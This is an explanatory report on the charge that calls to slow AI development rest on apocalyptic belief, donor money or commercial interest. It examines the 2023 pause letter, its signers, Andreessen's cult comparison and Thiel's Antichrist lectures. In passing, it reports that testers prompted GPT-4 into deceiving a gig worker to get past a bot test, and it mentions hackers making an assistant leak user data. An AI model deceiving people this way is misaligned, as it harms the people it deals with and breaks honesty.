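# The claim that calls to slow AI development rest on doomsday stories rather than technical evidence

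## What the accusation says and how it can be tested

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published a plan for laws that would slow the development of the most powerful AI systems. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the established companies they should restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported the exchange.

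Since 2023, politicians, investors and commentators have answered calls to slow AI by saying that such calls come from apocalyptic belief, donors' money or commercial interest rather than technical evidence. People on both the right and the left make this accusation. Some versions are plain abuse, while others are serious arguments about whom the public should believe.

### Frontier AI, pauses and "doomers"

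Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. At the end of 2026, those companies are mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Proposals to restrain AI development differ in ways that news coverage tends to blur. A pause stops some development for a set time. A moratorium bans it until some condition holds. Pacing slows it without stopping it. Amodei's plan is mostly pacing. Among other things, it would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a much stronger bill. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), it would ban "superintelligent" systems that surpass human abilities and "pause" work on other advanced systems until new safety regulations are in place. That "pause" has no end date, so it is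 really a moratorium. The same article describes Anthropic as "halting development" of its most advanced models, but the company had delayed one stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) is hostile to the people who worry about this risk, but it states their basic argument fairly: more intelligent beings can outcompete less intelligent ones, as humans outcompeted mastodons and Neanderthals, and AI is on its way to becoming more intelligent than humans. Much of the debate in 2026 concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. The fear is that this process will produce new systems faster than anyone can check them.

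Members of internet forums about peak oil were using the word "doomer" by 2005 for people who expected dwindling oil supplies to wreck the economy. It was later applied to climate pessimists, and in 2018 to a cartoon of a gloomy young man who has given up. Many of the earlier doomers thought collapse was unavoidable, which makes the word a poor fit for AI, where few of the people who get the label are fatalists. Someone who thinks disaster is certain has little reason to lobby for a law against it. The word is used mostly by these people's opponents, who apply it to anyone from a researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten to a campaigner who thinks catastrophe nearly certain. A person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or something comparable is called their "p(doom)". According to Palladium, most of the people labeled doomers first called themselves "AI safety"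 advocates, then switched to "AI alignment" when groups concerned with lesser harms adopted the first name.

### Four charges in one

The accusation packs together four charges, and they need different answers.

Some critics call the belief that AI threatens humanity quasi-religious. The weakest version of this charge is that talk of the end of humanity sounds like a sermon. The serious version is about how the belief spreads. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, points out that practically the entire AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalist community, a movement built around online writing about how to reason well. If people who share friends, employers and reading lists all agree, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

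People often confuse two versions of the charge that evidence is missing. In TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*, a columnist who acknowledges not working in AI reports having seen no convincing evidence that superintelligent AI will wipe out life on earth. New evidence could answer that charge. A Washington Post editorial, excerpted in The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*, goes further and says that even the people closest to AI have no "special knowledge" of what machines that do not yet exist will become. Experiments on today's models could not fully answer this second version. The same objection applies to predictions that future machines will be harmless, since nobody has special knowledge of that either.

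Another version of the accusation is that wealthy donors pay for the alarm. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), an article on President Trump's dismissal of AI takeover fears as a "hoax", reports that Sacks speaks of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". In the crude form of this claim, researchers say what their funders want to hear. In a better form, nobody lies, but only people who already agree with the donors can make a career of the subject.

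The charge of self-interest is that advocates want profit or power, but critics differ on what the companies gain. The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a partisan piece from the right, describes a would-be cartel of gatekeepers that wants to price smaller rivals out of the market. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money so fast that their finances could be the real reason for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that the choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

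Only the charge of missing evidence is about AI. The other three are about people. Any of them could be true of someone with excellent evidence, such as a devout believer who has run a careful experiment, and all three could be false of someone with no evidence.

Some of the charges conflict with each other. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, a partisan opinion piece for Blaze Media, makes all four: Anthropic's founders are "cultish", their warnings are science fiction, friendly organisations live on a backer's money, and all of this serves the company's business model. An accuser who calls the same person both a cultist and a cynical profiteer needs to explain how, because only the cultist believes the prophecy. Karpf instead writes that the insiders mean what they say and that it isn't just marketing hype, but that their belief is no reason for anybody else to believe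 it.

A milder mixture is coherent. People can sincerely hold a belief that suits them and, because it suits them, never examine it closely. This is more plausible than either extreme, but it drops the most exciting part of the accusation, that they are lying.

Opponents of a slowdown have stories of their own. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) studied "sociotechnical imaginaries", shared visions of the future that steer institutions, funding and law. They compared three manifestos: one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments stop it; one from the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology freed from restraints; and one from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which puts present harms to marginalised communities first. They found that all three present the future as more or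 less fixed unless the reader adopts the writer's remedy. They then looked for similar assumptions in policy. The US executive order of 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations as a trigger for regulation, which treats scale itself as dangerous. The Trump administration's order of 2025 framed AI as a race that America must win, which is closer to Andreessen's story. Such visions could shape policy by influencing which risks officials measure and which options they never consider. The study's evidence for this is suggestive at best, because it rests on one text per camp and shows only a resemblance between stories and rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev say they do not explain how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route.

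### Why the source of a belief does not settle it

Suppose a man who sells smoke alarms tells a homeowner that the wiring in the cellar is about to catch fire. He has an obvious motive, but it doesn't affect whether the wiring is sound, and the homeowner can find that out by inspecting it. Someone who concludes that the wiring must be fine because of who gave the warning commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging whether a claim is true by where it came from.

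Much of the writing about AI companies encourages this mistake. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), another partisan piece, starts from the rule that to understand what people do "you first have to understand where their interests lie". That rule is useful for predicting what Amodei will do next, but it doesn't help determine whether Anthropic's models are dangerous. X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, separate the two questions. They argue that the executives who back a slowdown may have self-serving reasons, but that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

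Supporters of slowing AI development also argue from motive. When critics call the warnings alarmist, Sanders replies that they are asking the public to trust the decency of the multibillionaires who own the AI companies. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* observes that people take insiders' alarm both as proof that the danger is serious and as proof that the industry wants an excuse to spend less.

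Motive still matters, though, because the companies selling AI also control access to the evidence. In a September 13 post to Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduced, Sacks wrote, "I don't see what you see in the lab." Few people do, but four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. In November 2026, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because the models themselves were helping. Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence, which one of its founders said was proprietary and could help competitors.

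Readers of that report have to trust METR, so its independence matters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) examined that independence. METR takes no money from AI companies, and said that none of its staff held Anthropic shares at the time. But it can work at Anthropic only as long as the company allows it, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. OpenAI released richer data about itself and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. The two companies may simply differ, but outsiders are less able to check the report's more dramatic finding.

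The strength of a warning as evidence depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and expects its maker to announce a real danger 90% of the time. If the maker has something to gain and would announce a danger 90% of the time even when there was none, the announcement is uninformative and the listener should stay at 10%. If the maker would raise a false alarm only 30% of the time, the listener should move to 25%. A bad motive can therefore make a warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it can't make the warning evidence of safety unless the maker is more likely to warn when its models are safe.

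### Six kinds of evidence about motive

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but six kinds of evidence bear on it. This report uses them to test all nine cases that follow, from the pause letter of March 2023 to the dispute over Anthropic's plan of November 2026.

The text of a proposal shows who would pay for it. Sacks, for example, complains that the requirements in Amodei's plan are fixed costs, which big labs can absorb and the makers of small custom models can't. Anyone can check that against the plan's wording. But a rule that burdens small firms might come from greed or from concern about safety, since safety advocates have long worried about small models that anybody can download and alter.

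Supporters' stated reasons are the easiest evidence to get and to fake. They are stronger evidence when a person gave them in private, or years before taking that position could earn them money. Even then, they show only that the person was sincere, and people who sign the same letter may have different reasons.

Funding attracts investigators because it leaves records. But a payment doesn't show whether the money or the opinion came first, since donors look for people who already agree with them. Other ties matter too. METR, for example, depends on AI companies for access to their models. The test also applies to critics. Jeff Bezos, who owns the Washington Post, cofounded an AI lab in 2025.

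Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than words, because an insincere speaker is less likely to take them. In September Sacks proposed a test of this kind. He said that if the labs found their unreleased models frightening, they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they didn't, everyone would know they had been after regulatory capture. Anthropic has since done a little of what he asked. It delayed the start of pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, and moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and related work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continues, so the sacrifice is smaller than it sounds. Sacks had also argued beforehand that caution may be good for business when a company fears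 product-liability claims and its customers dislike erratic models. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the company gives up beyond what it gains, and outsiders rarely know either amount.

Timing is probably the worst evidence, though it is the most tempting. There is nearly always an election, a share sale or a product launch nearby, so a suspicious reader can pick whichever one fits. Anthropic went public on November 19 and raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei's essay followed 11 days later. But Amodei had first called for a slowdown on September 12, before the share sale, when Sacks and his podcast co-hosts were suggesting that the wave of warnings was a "psyop" tied to election season.

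Public opinion is only indirect evidence of motive. If most people want AI slowed, the wish is not limited to a few donors or a couple of companies. Sanders cites polling in which most Americans say Congress is doing too little to regulate the technology. But their fear may have come from the campaign under suspicion, and no poll of the public can show whether the people who first raised the alarm believed it.

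## The 2023 pause letter and why people signed it

The first of the nine cases is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm. The letter is dated March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. If they couldn't arrange this quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

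Labs and independent experts would spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, strict enough that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research and the use of existing products could continue. The institute also asked for many measures that didn't depend on a pause, such as new regulators, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify synthetic media. The letter didn't define "more powerful". *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which the institute published on March 31, suggested a limit on the computation used to train a model but gave no figure.

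### Technical and speculative arguments

The institute presented the dangers as four questions. It asked whether to let machines flood people with propaganda, whether to automate away all the jobs, whether to build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace humans, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

The more technical part of the letter's case concerned existing models. The letter said that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks, and cited OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and a paper on early experiments with the model. It also said that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control such systems. It gave no source for this claim, though the claim was probably the least disputed in the letter.

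The questions about nonhuman minds concerned systems that nobody had built. For these, the letter cited books and conceptual papers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which reason from assumptions about how a very capable system would behave. It had no experiment to cite in which a model had escaped human control. The institute was fairly open about this in its FAQ, which said it was assuming that AI could come to match the best humans at almost any task, sooner than many people expected, and acknowledged that this assumption might be wrong. The FAQ also listed incidents involving existing systems. Researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could produce biochemical weapons instead, and testers had prompted GPT-4 into tricking a gig worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out. These incidents are reasons to worry about misuse and deception,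 but neither comes close to the loss of civilisation.

The letter also gave no reason to think that the next system after GPT-4 would be catastrophic, even if some later one could be. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, pointed this out in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*. He saw little chance that GPT-4's successor would threaten humanity, and expected a six-month pause to have almost no direct effect on progress, because labs could keep gathering data and improving their methods. He valued the pause as a chance for companies to practice stopping together while the stakes were low, in case they ever needed to do it again.

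Mowshowitz made two criticisms of the letter that its opponents could also have made. In his view, it mixed up ordinary harms such as job losses with extinction, which calls for different remedies. The letter also called for labs to develop powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". He thought no technology with wide social effects could ever meet that standard, and that anyone who wanted a ban should ask for one.

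### Critics of the industry attack the letter

Some of the sharpest attacks on the letter in its first two weeks came from people who had spent years criticising AI companies. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which reviews the dispute over this letter and a later statement on extinction, reports that nearly all the critics thought the signers were neglecting problems AI was already causing. Some researchers in AI ethics, the field that studies those problems, called the signers "doomers".

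In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed with the institute that misinformation, work and safety were three of the main risks of AI, but accused it of choosing the futuristic version of each. They argued that propaganda is easy to write but hard to spread, so they worried more about people trusting a tool that makes things up. The news site CNET had used one to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. On work, they pointed to companies using artists' work without payment and to workers earning less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic material for ChatGPT, rather than to a world without jobs. On safety, they feared that hackers could make an AI assistant hand over its user's personal data, rather than that machines would run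 out of control.

"Sci-fi" fits the institute's questions about nonhuman minds but not the ones about propaganda or jobs, where the two sides mostly disagreed about how the harm would happen and how far it would go. In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the long-term worries valid but said that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that a pause couldn't work, because language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how had spread, and a model about as capable as GPT-3 already ran on a 2020 laptop. This is a strong argument against recalling old models but a weaker one against pausing new ones, since only a handful of companies could train anything beyond GPT-4, and training at that scale takes specialised hardware that is hard to hide. It does mean that a pause would do little more than gain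 time, because many people will later be able to do what only a few companies can do now.

The Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023), published an angry reply on March 31. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote it. They had worked together on "Stochastic Parrots", a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" in the service of longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate today's decisions. They called longtermism a dangerous ideology. They wanted rules requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They also wrote that academics, many of whom depend on Silicon Valley for money, should not be the ones to decide.

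DAIR's statement contained an early version of most of what politicians and investors would later allege: a suspect ideology, an imaginary danger, and experts in someone's pay. It was also unfair in places. DAIR wrote that the letter addressed none of AI's ongoing harms, including the explosion of synthetic media, but had praised the letter's proposal for watermarking a few lines earlier. DAIR was right that the letter did not mention the workers who label data or the people whose writing and art companies had taken.

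"Stochastic Parrots" was the first work cited in the letter's first footnote, and its authors objected to the citation. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, also cited in the footnote, had argued that present-day AI could worsen threats such as nuclear war, and she said it didn't need human-level intelligence to do so. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist and president of the institute, replied that citing people only meant claiming that they endorsed that sentence. That is a poor defence, because the sentence was about the risks of "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and Bender and her co-authors had spent years warning people not to see that kind of intelligence in a language model. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who was also cited, stood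 by the letter.

Popular accounts were cruder. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* said that some of the letter's backers feared sentient machines like those in *The Terminator*, and quoted the philosopher Émile Torres, who said longtermists had first promoted advanced AI as "this messianic thing". The institute's stated worry is that a very competent system could do great damage in pursuit of the wrong objective, whether or not it is sentient.

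Critics also suspected commercial motives, though they disagreed about whose. Elon Musk signed the letter, his foundation was a major donor to the institute, and he founded xAI, a rival to OpenAI, the same year. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, also signed. A pause would have held back OpenAI, the leader, and given others time to catch up. Tegmark called this theory hilarious and told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter. Kapoor and Narayanan thought the letter helped the leading companies, because it made their products look all-powerful and gave them an excuse for secrecy. Both theories could be partly true, but they need different evidence, and nobody produced much for either.

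Fox Business soon repeated the word "Fearmongering" in the headline of *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. DAIR had used the word to argue for stricter regulation of AI companies, but people who wanted no regulation could use it just as easily.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that the focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Many others made the same argument in 2023, usually without evidence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) restates this argument formally to test it. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper does not come from a neutral source, but it sets out every step of its reasoning.

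In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- it increases hype about AI and investment in it;
- it lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they ask to regulate themselves;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

Another premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to show that one of them is false or unsupported.

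Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it would also explain the growth in fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Their reply about the executives is that rich industries have always had a strong influence on policy, and that tobacco and energy companies used theirs to play down risks. They accept that executives who lobby for self-regulation may well draw attention away from current problems, but they don't think executives get their influence from talk of extinction.

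They see little sign that companies steer discussion towards the distant future. Google faced a present-day embarrassment in 2024, when it took an image generator offline because its pictures were historically inaccurate. A company that frightens people about the future also risks being regulated now. Still, they concede that very abstract talk about future systems could distract people, particularly if a company uses it to belittle current harms.

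President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto is weaker evidence than Swoboda and colleagues suggest, because the legislature had already spent time on the bill.

The remaining premise, which links these effects to distraction, is that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. It might instead make people more alert to both. Swoboda and colleagues point out that searches for AI ethics and funding for AI ethics organisations held steady or grew as fear of extinction spread. They acknowledge some trade-offs, such as whether to prioritise cleaning biased training data, but conclude that the distraction claim is largely unsupported.

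They are right that proponents haven't proved that stories of extinction crowd out other worries about AI, but they haven't shown that the claim is false. If the ChatGPT boom explains the rise in investment, it could also explain the rise in searches for AI ethics, and those searches might have risen even more without the talk of extinction. Researchers have since tested the claim with experiments, which are a better way to find out.

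Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to setting priorities by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Their argument doesn't depend on measuring attention. If AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 80 million lives. Counting a trillion people who would otherwise have been born later adds ten billion, which is more than the whole present population. No violation of anyone's rights today can compete with that, so this way of reasoning inevitably distracts the people who use it from present harms.

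Loi and colleagues object that the 1% is a guess. Nobody can work out the odds of the end of the world from repeated trials, as they could with a coin, and surveys of experts only collect opinions. They also suspect that the method favours dangers with a short, easily modelled path to disaster. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a global threat, and that slower route to collapse gets much less attention.

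This is the best version of the distraction argument. It counts against some longtermist thinking, but less against the pause letter, because the institute included no such calculation and didn't appeal to future generations. If the 1% were right, an expected loss of 80 million lives would alarm even someone who cares only about people now alive. Loi and colleagues add that long-term risks are convenient for AI companies because they don't threaten today's profits, but a halt to training new models would. They also accuse people who worry about superintelligence of treating it as inevitable, but asking for a pause assumes that its development can be slowed.

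### Why people signed

Most of this argument was about the letter's authors and a few celebrities. For their paper *Why They're Worried* (2023), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at MIT, contacted other signers. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public and nearly every early signer from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers, among them professors of computer science and law, software developers and company heads on five continents.

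Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and some didn't think it was the right step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One person admitted not reading the whole letter. Struckman and Kupiec also report that a large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter.

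People signed the 2023 pause letter because they thought the industry was moving too fast and wanted somebody to notice. Some hoped to make it easier for companies to be cautious, since a firm that slows down alone falls behind its rivals. Others wanted to alert regulators or the public.

The signatories' most basic worry was that companies were selling systems that nobody understood. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped with the letter, had asked a researcher who tested GPT-4 whether it had developed goals of its own, and the researcher answered, "We have no idea." Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, contrasted the industry with civil engineering, where an engineer with a new way to build a bridge doesn't simply put one up and let the public try it.

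Other worries were closer to everyday life. Barto feared that propagandists would use AI to manipulate politics, and Vardi expected better phishing emails. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, thought criminals would clone people's voices to stage fake kidnappings. Most interviewees mentioned jobs. Alessandro Perilli, who had worked on one of the world's biggest automation projects at the software company Red Hat, said he had never before felt that technology seriously threatened jobs. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, worried that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest countries. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry about the pay and treatment of content moderators in poorer countries, the kind of harm that DAIR had accused the letter's supporters of overlooking.

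A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, said even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be sufficient reason not to build powerful AI, and he considered anything beyond GPT-4 unsafe to develop. But Vardi, asked about doomsday, said it "is not upon us" and declined to say whether it was coming.

His answer shows why the finding about the apocalypse is hard to interpret. Struckman and Kupiec did not ask about extinction in their questionnaires. They asked, among other things, what made people nervous about AI and whether misaligned systems were a greater concern than malicious use. Someone who answered with misinformation and jobs may think extinction absurd, unlikely, or less urgent. "A large majority" is therefore the students' interpretation of what people chose to talk about, and they give no count.

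Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and describe the sample as exceptionally small and biased. It contains only people who signed, so it can't represent AI researchers in general. About a quarter of the people they contacted replied, and those most eager to explain themselves may have been the ones who disliked being associated with the other signers. By May 5 the institute counted 27,565 signatures (Struckman and Kupiec put the figure above 50,000). Wired's claim, quoted by MIT News, that "relatively few" of the signers were worried about a looming threat to humanity therefore went beyond the evidence. The study shows that many serious people signed for reasons unrelated to doomsday, but it can't establish what most of the signers believed.

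Not everyone who signed the letter agreed with its claims, which makes it harder to dismiss the signers as a sect. It also makes their names weaker evidence that AI might kill everyone. The letter became famous because experts signed it, but a signature from someone who disagreed with almost every line doesn't support its most dramatic claims.

### What the authors believed

These interviews don't reveal the authors' motives. According to the Future of Life Institute, its staff wrote the letter in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several AI organisations, and the other signers saw it only when they were asked to sign. The institute was openly concerned with existential risk, and so were some prominent signers. Mowshowitz lists Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both Skype and the institute, and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute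 and thought the letter didn't go far enough.

Six months later, Tegmark explained his aims to Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*. He had never expected an immediate pause. He wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI should slow down, because people were afraid of being called scaremongers. In June, Fortune (2023) reported that Musk likewise hadn't expected anyone to agree and had wanted to put his view on the record. No lab paused, but the letter did rather well by these aims. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that it had helped make it normal to express deep fears about AI.

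The letter was partly a tactic. Its drafters feared extinction, but they worded it so that people who didn't could also sign. Mowshowitz was sure that they had deliberately mixed extinction with other dangers. Every signer could read the letter's questions about replacing humanity, so this wasn't a trick, but it made the fear of extinction look more widely shared than it was.

Tegmark's own grounds for worry were largely theoretical. He told Albergotti that Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that humans should expect to lose control once machines outsmarted them, and that no one had convincingly refuted the prediction. A sceptic can fairly answer that whoever makes a prediction has to prove it. Tegmark instead wanted to put the burden of proof on the companies, which would have to show, as drug makers do, that a more powerful system was safe before building it.

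## The comparison of AI risk with an apocalyptic religion

Marc Andreessen made the best-known accusation that fear of AI is quasi-religious eleven weeks after the pause letter appeared. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that people who expect AI to destroy humanity have formed an apocalypse cult. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in technology start-ups. He later said on a podcast that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as Shin (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*.

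### Panic, profit and cults

Andreessen begins by arguing that AI has set off a moral panic, as electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet did before it. In a moral panic, fear spreads from person to person until many people believe that a technology will ruin society. He accepts that some technologies have done harm and that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, but he says the panic then inflates the concern until nobody can deal with it sensibly.

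This is a fair reason to be wary of any new alarm, but his evidence comes from the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old scares about technology. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, asked where the archive records the people who predicted harm correctly. In the 1920s, for example, several public health researchers correctly warned that leaded petrol would poison people. Judging how much weight a new warning deserves requires counting the true alarms as well as the false ones.

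Andreessen then asks who gains from the panic. He borrows an idea about how restrictive laws get passed that the economist Bruce Yandle named "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported bans on alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because they profited from illegal sales. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals. The believers supply the moral case, but the companies shape the rules and win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Congress passed it after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and those banks are now much larger.

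The model explains how honest people can help to build a cartel. But Andreessen says this happens "even when the Baptists are right", so the model can't show that the danger is imaginary. It is a reason to check proposed rules closely for favours to big companies. Establishing whether AI companies have sought such favours requires evidence about their conduct.

Andreessen also applies the model too broadly when he writes that anyone paid by a university, think tank or newspaper to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. A bootlegger makes money from the ban itself, while a professor usually gets the same salary whether or not Congress passes one. If having a financial interest is enough, Andreessen is also a bootlegger, on the other side. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to a count by The Information cited in TIME, and strict regulation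 could hurt them.

Andreessen says that attacking motives isn't enough, so he also addresses the argument itself. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a category error. He argues that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also calls the belief unscientific, asking what its testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says believers mostly answer only that nobody can prove it won't happen.

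He still has to explain why some of the technology's own inventors believe it. He suggests that some want to seem important, because saying they may have doomed the world implies that their work matters, while others are paid to say it and the rest have joined a cult. To support the comparison with a cult, he takes Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI into it in brackets. In his version, the transformation is the arrival of AI, and the dramatic events that might change the outcome are bans and air strikes on data centres. The devout few are the "doomers", whose reward is to have others admit that they were right.

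The idea of air strikes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. He wrote in Time that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre to enforce a worldwide ban. The pause letter did not ask for air strikes. Jacobs, who doesn't himself believe that AI will kill everyone, objected that Andreessen treats Yudkowsky as typical when he is about as unusual a critic of AI as one could find.

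The comparison partly fits, since a fairly small group expects a change greater than any in history and thinks it urgent to act. But millenarians usually look forward to the end because they expect to be saved, whereas people who fear extinction by AI expect to die with everyone else and want to prevent that. Wikipedia's description of millenarianism ends with a "new, purified world", for which Andreessen's bracketed equivalent is only "AI bans".

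### Thiel's Antichrist

Andreessen thought that a likeness to religion discredited the fear of AI. Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, is by contrast a Christian who takes the biblical end times seriously, and he described people who want to halt technology as playing a part in them.

He did this in four private lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco, beginning on September 15, 2025. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), like many news reports, relied on the Washington Post's account of recordings. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) is the better guide to the argument because the magazine obtained its own recordings.

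In the first lecture, Thiel described the modern Antichrist as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He then said, "It's someone like Greta or Eliezer", according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist*, a summary of the Post's report. He meant the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. In the second lecture, he called Thunberg, Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want a world government to stop science. According to Reason, he never explicitly identified the Antichrist. Gizmodo pointed out that Thiel had once funded Yudkowsky.

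Thiel makes a political argument that doesn't depend on the Bible. Frightened people will accept a government strong enough to protect them. Dangers that cross borders, such as AI or nuclear war, seem to call for a world government, and nobody would be left outside it to restrain whoever ran it. Thiel finds this argument in two passages of scripture, from which he concludes that the Antichrist will come to power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". His concerns extend beyond AI to tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions, which he counts as parts of an "Antichrist-like system".

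Anyone who wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI should answer the political argument. Such a ban would need inspectors and a way to punish violators, and governments could abuse both. But this is a drawback of one remedy and has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The argument is also much weaker against a national law than against a world authority.

In March 2026 Peter Thiel repeated his lectures on the Antichrist near the Vatican. Catholic universities that had at first been associated with the lectures later denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter. In July he and Sam Wolfe published their second essay on the subject in First Things, a religious journal. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objected that if regulators are legionnaires of the Antichrist, nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith. He also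 found it too convenient that Thiel's Antichrist looks just like the people who want to regulate Thiel, although he didn't think this made the theology insincere.

Yudkowsky replied that, as he understood it, authorities from several denominations considered Thiel's view incompatible with conventional Christian belief. Thiel expects a catastrophe this century and urges his listeners to resist it, so he fits Andreessen's checklist for a millenarian at least as well as Yudkowsky does.

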